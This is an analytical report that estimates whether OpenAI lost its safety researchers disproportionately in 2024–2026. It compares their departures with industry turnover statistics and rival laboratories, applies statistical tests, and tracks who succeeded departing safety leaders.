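The size of the safety group matters more here than in the comparison with other OpenAI staff. If the group had 60 members and lost 14, the expected number of departures would be 9.2 and the ratio of actual to expected would be 1.5. Chance would produce at least 14 departures about 7% of the time. If the group had 30 members and lost only the ten people Goldman names, the ratio would be 2.2, and chance would produce a loss at least that large about 1% of the time.

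OpenAI's senior leaders outside safety also left more often than they would have at SignalFire's rate. At that rate, about two of the 14 on Altman's November 2023 list would have left or resigned by the end of September 2024, but four did. On the longer roster of 22, between three and four would have left, but eight did. The first difference could easily be chance, and the second relies on a roster that probably omits leaders who stayed.

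### Official US turnover statistics

Government statistics don't depend on LinkedIn profiles, but they cover a much wider range of work. The US information sector includes film studios, broadcasters and telephone companies as well as software publishers and internet companies. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey News Release* (2026), separations in the sector averaged 2.8% of employment per month in both 2024 and 2025 (the table labels these monthly rates "annual average"). In 2024 the sector had 972,000 separations, equal to about a third of its jobs.

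The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026) divides separations into three categories: quits, which are generally voluntary; layoffs and discharges, which are involuntary; and a third category that covers retirement, death, disability and transfers to another location of the same firm. The third category isn't useful here because transfers within OpenAI don't count as departures.

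The benchmark for the safety group should be the quit rate, not the total separation rate, because the total includes layoffs and OpenAI was more than doubling its staff. Quits averaged 1.5% a month in 2024, and at that rate a group of 30 would have 4.2 resignations in ten months. At least one of the 14 safety departures, Aschenbrenner's, was a dismissal, and Izmailov's may have been another. The remaining 12 or 13 are about three times the expected number, the same result as with SignalFire's rate. At the total separation rate of 2.8% a month, the group would lose 7.4 people, which makes 14 departures look about twice the normal number.

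Dismissals are harder to compare because the Bureau puts an employee fired for an alleged leak in the same category as people laid off when a company closes an office. It's therefore better to leave out OpenAI's dismissals and compare its resignations with the Bureau's figures for quits.

Short-tenure staff also distort the comparison, because the official rates count every separation, not how many of an original group have left. If 90 people at a company with 100 jobs stay all year and the other ten jobs each change hands three times, the company has 30 separations, a rate of 30%, but only ten of the original 100 employees have left. Film production, which uses many short contracts, probably raises the information sector's figures in this way. The estimate of 4.2 expected resignations is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for a stable research team.

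Monthly figures are also too erratic to use by themselves. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 3. Total separations levels and rates by industry and region* gives the information sector's rate as 2.5% in July 2026 and, provisionally, 4.1% in October. Over a year, a company would lose 26% of its staff at the July rate and 40% at the October rate. Layoffs and discharges rose by 25,000 in October, more than total separations did, so workers' willingness to leave doesn't explain the jump.

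The sector's quit rate was 1.1% in August 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 4. Quits levels and rates by industry and region*. At that rate, about 11 of the 200 people in OpenAI's broad safety group would have resigned in the roughly five months after Kolter testified. The press named three to five people who left that group without being dismissed. Even if reporters missed several more, the number of resignations would have been ordinary for the sector.

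For AI researchers, though, the sector's quit rate may be too low a benchmark. It fell from 1.8% a month in 2021 to 1.3% in 2025, while many technology workers found it harder to get another job. SignalFire (2026) put technology hiring at 75% of its pre-pandemic level. Over the same years, AI companies offered some researchers millions of dollars to move.

### Researchers at rival laboratories

Zeki Data, a British company, has studied a group more similar to OpenAI's safety researchers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's analysis of 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. The analysis excludes managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff, such as sales and recruiting teams. Like SignalFire, Zeki used public information and may have missed people.

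In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 of these specialists for every one it lost. OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

A ratio of arrivals to departures differs from an attrition rate because it also depends on hiring. Two laboratories might each have 100 researchers and lose 10 in a year, which is an attrition rate of 10%. If one hires 20 people and the other hires 100, their ratios are 2 and 10.

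Adding the growth rate makes a rough conversion possible. If a laboratory hires *r* people for each one it loses, every departure comes with a net gain of *r* − 1. Departures as a share of the opening headcount are therefore

growth rate ÷ (r − 1).

Zeki found that OpenAI's research and engineering headcount had grown by about 97% a year since 2022. Dividing 97% by 4.7 gives an annual departure rate of 21% of opening headcount. That is probably too high, since some of the people who left would have been new hires who weren't in the opening headcount. Dividing departures by the average headcount during the year gives 14% instead. For Anthropic, which grew by 152% a year, the corresponding rates are 7% and 4%.

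The calculation combines a ratio for 2025 with average growth over several years, so neither range is precise. DeepMind's ratio changed too much for the method to work. At its 27% growth rate, a ratio of 12 implies that 2.5% left in a year, while a ratio of 2 implies 27%.

Still, the range for OpenAI approximates the missing departure rate for its other researchers. At 14% to 21% a year, a group of 30 would lose between 3.5 and 5.3 people in ten months, and SignalFire's 4.6 falls inside that range. Safety staff in 2024 therefore left roughly three or four times as often as OpenAI's researchers and engineers did in 2025. The years differ, but the other researchers' rate was, if anything, probably lower in 2024, because Meta was recruiting heavily from OpenAI in 2025.

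Of the 29 authors Zeki counted on DeepMind's paper describing AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, 13 have left the company. That is 45%, almost the same share as in Kokotajlo's estimate, but the paper came out in 2021, so the losses took about five years. The annual rate is 11%, close to SignalFire's 12% for DeepMind as a whole. The group includes some of the most sought-after scientists in the field, among them John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for the work and left for Anthropic in June 2026. Their prominence evidently didn't make them leave as fast as OpenAI's safety staff did. DeepMind also moved most of the authors to other projects during the year to July 2026, but the 13 departures do not include those transfers.

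EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reported an investor's estimate that the median Anthropic employee had worked there for about nine months. As with OpenAI's short average tenure, growth alone can explain this, because a company that grows by 152% a year doubles about every nine months.

### Founders and leaders elsewhere

Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, has lost cofounders quickly. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in late 2025, and Zoph and Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Weng was the fourth cofounder to leave within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Four departures would be 67% of a founding group of six or 40% of a group of ten. Even 40% is comparable with the losses among OpenAI's leaders.

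Zoph's exit also shows that resignations can be hard to separate from dismissals. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that Murati told staff the company had terminated his employment. Simo told OpenAI staff that Zoph had told Murati two days earlier that he was thinking of leaving. Official statistics would probably count his exit as a discharge, though he had another job waiting.

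Weng then returned to OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve later AI systems. She still counts as a 2024 departure, but because she returned, a list of former safety leaders made in late 2026 would overstate how many left permanently.

Other AI laboratories also lost well-known leaders. In August 2026, Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left after 27 years at Google to launch a start-up with three colleagues. The same afternoon, Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind to become its chairman, a change that would not count as a departure. Sutskever's start-up, Safe Superintelligence, lost its chief executive and cofounder, Daniel Gross, to Meta. These cases do not give a departure rate, because nobody has compared them with a full list of leaders, but they make it hard to treat the 2026 departures of OpenAI executives as unique to OpenAI.

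### Safety researchers at other laboratories

The best comparison for Kokotajlo's group would be safety researchers at Anthropic and DeepMind. Company-wide rates there are only a stand-in, because safety researchers' rates could differ from them, as they did at OpenAI.

Movement between the laboratories also complicates the comparison. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024. When a safety researcher makes this move, OpenAI's attrition rises and Anthropic gains someone who is probably less likely to leave soon, having just chosen to join. The same moves could therefore partly explain both a high departure rate at OpenAI and a low one at Anthropic. OpenAI would still have lost those researchers, but the field as a whole would have lost fewer safety researchers than OpenAI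 did.

A count of departures from a rival's safety team could settle much of this. If a team of 30 had lost five or fewer people over the same ten months, the difference from OpenAI's 14 would be statistically significant under Fisher's exact test (p = 0.03 with five departures). With six departures, it would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance. At Anthropic's company-wide rate, such a team would have lost about three people.

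## When a loss is disproportionate

Losing 14 of 30 people in ten months is a heavy loss, but whether it was disproportionate depends on what it is compared with. There are four reasonable tests. A loss is disproportionate under the *rate test* if safety staff left at a higher rate than a fair comparison group, and under the *chance test* if more of them left than luck would explain. It meets the *capacity test* if the company lost a larger share of its ability to do safety research than of its ability to do everything else. It meets the *leadership test* if safety work lost a larger share of its leaders and experienced staff than other work did.

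These tests can give different results. When OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment and transferred its members, the attrition rate was zero, but the company no longer had a team for that work. Heidecke was about one in 200 safety staff, so his resignation barely changes the attrition rate, but he was in charge of many of the others. If the invented company had replaced the five safety staff who left with equally good people within a week, its safety team would have kept its capacity despite an attrition rate of 50%.

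### A threshold for the rate test

AI companies have no agreed threshold for a disproportionate departure rate, but US employment guidelines contain a threshold for selection rates that is easy to borrow. Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under their *four-fifths rule*, the agencies generally see evidence of adverse impact when an employer selects people of one race, sex or ethnic group at less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. An employer that hires 50% of its male applicants and 30% of its female applicants has a ratio of 60%, well below the threshold.

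The rule has no legal bearing on OpenAI's safety staff, because working on AI safety is not a protected characteristic and most of the people who left resigned. But it can still serve as a benchmark for comparing retention rates. By Kokotajlo's figures, OpenAI kept 53% of its AGI safety staff, and by PatrickLV's, it kept 94% of everyone else. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.57.

| Comparison group | Its retention | Safety staff's retention | Ratio |
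|---|---|---|---|
| All other OpenAI staff | 94% | 53% | 0.57 |
| Staff leaving at SignalFire's rate for OpenAI | 85% | 53% | 0.63 |
| Other junior researchers, if there were 200 | 82.5% | 58% | 0.70 |
| Other junior researchers, if there were 100 | 65% | 58% | 0.89 |
| Leaders outside safety, Altman's list | 71% | 55% | 0.77 |
| Leaders outside safety, with eight added | 64% | 55% | 0.87 |

The retention rate for safety staff differs between rows because the comparisons with leaders exclude Schulman from the safety group, and the comparisons with junior researchers exclude all senior people. In the junior rows, all junior leavers outside the safety group are assumed to have been researchers, which probably makes the ratio look better for OpenAI than it was.

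OpenAI's loss of safety staff is far past the threshold for disproportionate when compared with losses across the whole company. The fairest comparison is with other researchers of similar rank, and its result depends on how many of those researchers OpenAI employed.

The four-fifths rule is also rather insensitive to differences in departure rates, because it compares the shares of staff who stayed. If the safety group had 60 members and lost 14, its retention would be 77%, and the ratio to everyone else's would be 0.81, just above the threshold, even though safety staff had left at almost four times their colleagues' rate. The result also depends on the length of the period. If people had left at a steady pace, the ratio would have taken nearly four months to fall below 0.8. For these reasons, the rate ratio is the better measure, and the 0.57 is mainly useful as a sign that the gap was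 large by a standard that wasn't designed for OpenAI.

### Chance, and groups chosen afterwards

Under the 1978 guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths may not count as adverse impact if few people are involved and the difference isn't statistically significant. Thirty people is a small group, but at SignalFire's departure rate for OpenAI, the chance of a group that size losing 14 or more is only about 1 in 20,000.

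One objection to that probability is that a company of 770 people has many small teams, and in any given year one of them is likely to lose an unusually large share of its staff. Someone who notices that team first and then calculates how unlikely its losses were will get a very small probability even if the losses were entirely due to luck.

An analyst can allow for this. If OpenAI's staff made up about 25 separate groups of 30, the chance that at least one group would lose 14 or more people is roughly 25 times 1 in 20,000, or 1 in 800. An analyst would have to search about 1,000 unrelated groups to have even a 5% chance of finding such a loss. The objection weakens the cautious count much more. A given group of 30 has about a 1% chance of losing at least ten people, the number Goldman names, but the chance that at least one of 25 groups does so is roughly one in four.

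The better reply is that the main safety team was identified before its members left. OpenAI announced Superalignment in July 2023 and named its leaders, its task and its deadline. *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023) listed Safety Systems and Preparedness alongside Superalignment that December, before any of the 2024 exits. Concern about departures began even earlier. Obsolete noted that safety staff who left OpenAI in an earlier wave had founded Anthropic.

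Testing a team defined in advance doesn't require the correction for 25 groups, but it does require a count of the team's members. Superalignment had about 27 people in early May 2024, or about 29 including Saunders and Aschenbrenner, who had already left. At SignalFire's rate, a team of that size would have under a 3% chance of losing nine or more people in ten months. Saunders, Aschenbrenner, Sutskever and Leike were certainly members, so the team lost at least nine people if five or more of the other 15 on PatrickLV's list of safety leavers were also members and not just close collaborators. That seems likely, but no public roster confirms it.

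The reply is much weaker for loosely defined groups. Kokotajlo decided whom to include in his group of 30, and he described it in August 2024, when he already knew who had left. If he overlooked 30 people who stayed, the true loss was 14 out of 60. At SignalFire's rate, a group of 60 would lose 14 or more people about 7% of the time. With about a dozen groups of that size in the company, at least one would more likely than not lose that many.

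Even with the larger group of 60, chance is a poor explanation for why safety staff left so much more often than their colleagues in 2024. If safety staff had left at the 5.9% rate that PatrickLV's tally gives for the other 710 employees, the probability of losing 14 of 60 would be around 1 in 100,000. Chance might explain, however, why they left more often than is normal at OpenAI over several years.

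Even if researchers name the team in advance, they can still choose the dates after they know who left. The ten months from November 2023 begin with the board crisis and end just after most of the known safety departures. People study this period because of what happened in it, and a three-year period chosen in 2023 would probably give a lower yearly departure rate.

### How much safety work OpenAI could still do

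By Kokotajlo's figures, AGI safety staff made up 3.9% of OpenAI's employees in November 2023 (30 of 770). If OpenAI hired no replacements, their share fell to 0.9% by September 2024, when 16 of the 30 remained and OpenAI had about 1,700 employees.

The safety team's share of staff fell to less than a quarter of its earlier level, but departures caused only part of that drop. If all 30 people had stayed, hiring elsewhere would still have cut their share by more than half, to 1.8%. Growth in the rest of the company reduced the share by a factor of 2.2, and departures reduced it by a further factor of 1.9.

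To keep AGI safety staff at 3.9% of its workforce, OpenAI would have needed about 66 of them by September 2024, 50 more than it had. It isn't obvious that the group should have grown in proportion to the company, since hiring 500 people to sell ChatGPT subscriptions doesn't create a need for another 20 alignment researchers. The fall from 30 people to 16 is the better measure of what the group could do, while the fall in share is better evidence of the company's priorities.

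On the other hand, the amount of safety work has grown. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote in a July 2026 memo that the company was training models much faster and releasing them sooner, according to Zeff. Chen concluded that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever. By that measure, a safety team has to grow to keep up.

#### Transfers and new hires

Several things offset the loss. Some Superalignment research continued elsewhere in the company, as Kokotajlo and Kolter both said.

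According to Piedmont Exedra, Rosie Campbell testified that members of the dissolved teams could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but that she left because she saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do. Staff who transfer may therefore stop working on the same problem. If the 16 people who remained could spend only half their time on long-term risk, they would equal eight full-time staff, or 0.5% of the company. If OpenAI had instead hired 14 equally capable replacements, the share would have been 1.8%.

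It is easier to show that OpenAI is recruiting safety staff than to count how many it has hired. The company has advertised for researchers to work on the safety of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. People whose earlier work was outside safety or alignment can apply, which widens the pool of candidates but means that some recruits would need time to learn the field. In April 2026, OpenAI launched a fellowship for outside researchers to do independent safety work, according to The Next Web. Fellows add some capacity but don't appear in the headcount.

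Safety staffing looks healthier when the broad group is counted. Kolter's 200 people were about 4.4% of OpenAI's staff if the company had 4,500 employees, or 3.3% if it had 6,000. These shares aren't comparable with the 0.9% for 2024, because most of the 200 would not have met Kokotajlo's definition.

Rival laboratories are a fairer comparison for the broad group. Subtracting OpenAI from Olson's count leaves about 173 safety staff among at least 6,500 employees at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI combined, or no more than 2.7%. xAI's safety team had two or three people, according to Mentat. Unless the companies define safety work very differently, OpenAI had at least as large a share of its staff on safety in 2026 as its competitors did.

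This research also requires computing power. Fortune reported that Superalignment never received the 20% share OpenAI had promised, as Obsolete noted in October 2024. Even before anyone left, the team could probably do much less than one would expect from its headcount.

#### Spreading safety work across the company

OpenAI justifies its reorganisations by saying that safety work does more good when it is close to model development. Chen told WIRED that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. According to The Next Web, critics say a safety team that reports to the head of research is less independent and has less power to delay a launch.

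The two sides made similar arguments about Preparedness a month later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, observed that no single team now has an overall view of catastrophic risk. OpenAI, which denies disbanding the team, replied that it has strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to Saachi Jain.

If Chen is right, headcounts understate OpenAI's capacity for safety work, because one safety researcher who works with the people training a model may influence it more than three who review it just before launch. This is plausible but hard to check from outside, because OpenAI doesn't publish how often safety staff delayed or changed a launch. One former employee told Obsolete that even insiders could not tell who was working on which safety commitment.

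The length of safety testing is a crude proxy for capacity. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. A company spokesperson disputed this and said its safety practices were still rigorous. Shorter testing would mean less scrutiny of each model, which the capacity test is meant to detect. It would not prove that OpenAI was short of people, since better tools or commercial pressure could also shorten testing.

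Losing a few people can also matter a great deal to a particular job. The three people OpenAI fired in October 2026 were about 1.5% of its safety staff, but two had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. All three feared that OpenAI might retreat from a recent safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said it had not abandoned the commitment.

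### Who took over the safety posts

OpenAI filled most of its vacant safety leadership posts quickly. The main exceptions were the head of Preparedness, a post that stayed empty for at least nine months, and the leadership posts on teams the company closed.

| Post | Who left it | Who took over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | | | |
| Head of alignment | Leike, May 2024 | Schulman | Short |
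| Head of alignment | Schulman, August 2024 | Mia Glaese, in the post by July 2026 | Unknown |
| Head of Preparedness | Madry, July 2024 | Candela, with Weng | None reported |
| Head of Preparedness | Candela, about March 2025 | Scandinaro, 2026 | At least nine months |
| Head of Preparedness | Scandinaro, summer 2026 | Separate leaders for each risk, under Jain | No single successor |
| Head of Safety Systems | Weng, November 2024 | Heidecke | Weeks at most |
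| Head of Safety Systems | Heidecke, July 2026 | Jain, at first as interim head | None |
| Head of AGI Readiness | Brundage, October 2024 | Nobody; team closed | Not applicable |
| Head of Mission Alignment | Achiam, early 2026 | Nobody; team closed | Not applicable |
| **Outside safety** | | | |
| Chief scientist | Sutskever, May 2024 | Pachocki | Two weeks or so at most |
| Head of applications | Simo, July 2026 | Brockman took on her duties | None |
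| Chief revenue officer | Dresser, August 2026 | Rajic | None |
| Head of data centres | Malone, August 2026 | At least three people | No single successor |

OpenAI made Pachocki chief scientist the month Sutskever left, but it dissolved the team Sutskever had led with Leike. In 2023, after Dave Willner stepped down as head of trust and safety, OpenAI had similarly given up looking for a successor and replaced his division with the three newer teams.

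Schulman succeeded Leike and held the role for about three months. He then left for Anthropic to deepen his "focus on AI alignment" (Fortune, 2024), which suggests that he did not think OpenAI was the best place for it. Glaese was head of alignment by July 2026, but it is unclear when she started or how long the post was vacant.

#### Preparedness

Madry, Candela and Scandinaro each ran Preparedness for less than a year. After Madry moved, Tejal Patwardhan, who had graduated from Harvard in 2020, managed the team's daily work under Candela. Candela stepped down around the end of March 2025, and OpenAI announced no replacement. Obsolete reported that the work was spread across several teams and that a committee called the Safety Advisory Group took over safety governance. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, chaired the committee, a role with a one-year term.

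OpenAI decided in December 2025 that it wanted a head of Preparedness, which makes it harder to see the arrangement as a sensible way to do without one. It offered $555,000 a year plus equity, according to Fortune, and Altman warned applicants that the job would be stressful. The company hired Scandinaro, a well-qualified candidate who came from an AGI safety role at Anthropic, as *OpenAI poached its new safety executive from Anthropic* reported. He had moved to other work within about eight months.

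#### Safety Systems

Safety Systems had a much smoother succession. Heidecke had joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021, so he knew the company well when he replaced Weng. Jain had also led safety teams at OpenAI before she replaced him. In July 2026 the company called her the interim head and said it was looking for a permanent one. On 18 August a spokesperson called her "our head of safety", which may mean her appointment had become permanent or may just be loose wording.

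Weng returned to OpenAI in 2026, days after saying she was leaving Thinking Machines Lab. According to Axios, being a cofounder was affecting her health and she wanted a more focused job. OpenAI has regained an experienced former safety leader, but her return fills a safety post only if her new work on self-improving AI turns out to include one.

#### Posts outside safety

OpenAI did not always replace other leaders faster than safety leaders. Rajic was ready to succeed Dresser immediately, but nobody took over Simo's whole job. When Simo went on medical leave in April 2026, several executives divided her duties, with Brockman taking charge of the product teams. He kept that role when she stepped down in July and also became responsible for sales and marketing strategy. Short tenures also occurred outside safety, as Dresser had been chief revenue officer for less than a year.

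The clearest difference is that OpenAI closed three safety teams shortly before or after their leaders left, while its sales, product and data centre operations all continued under new managers. That would count as a greater loss of leadership for safety, but the comparison covers only a handful of posts, and OpenAI also drops commercial projects when its strategy changes.

#### Lost experience

A successor appointed the day a post falls vacant can still know much less than the person who left. Sutskever had worked at OpenAI for about eight years, Schulman for almost nine, Brundage for more than six, Achiam for nine and Heidecke for about five, a total of some 37 years. TalentProfile gives an average tenure of 16 months for OpenAI's American staff. At that average, about 28 employees would have the same combined service.

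Most of the company's earlier policy researchers had left too. Obsolete counted 29 authors who had been at OpenAI on four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020, though it may have counted some people twice. It found that only five were still there in October 2024. That is a loss of roughly 30% a year over about five years, compared with the 18% that SignalFire's data imply for the company. Not all of these authors were safety staff, and several left together to found Anthropic, so this is better evidence of lost experience than of a high departure rate in safety work.

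OpenAI also lost experienced people outside safety, and one small group allows a direct comparison. In May 2024 the company put five senior employees besides Altman on its new Safety and Security Committee. Madry, Weng and Schulman worked on safety, Knight ran security, and Pachocki was chief scientist. By April 2025 all three safety leaders had left the company or changed jobs, while Obsolete reported that Knight and Pachocki were still in the same or similar roles. But if three of the five had been picked at random, they would have been the three safety leaders one time in ten, and Knight also left in January 2026.
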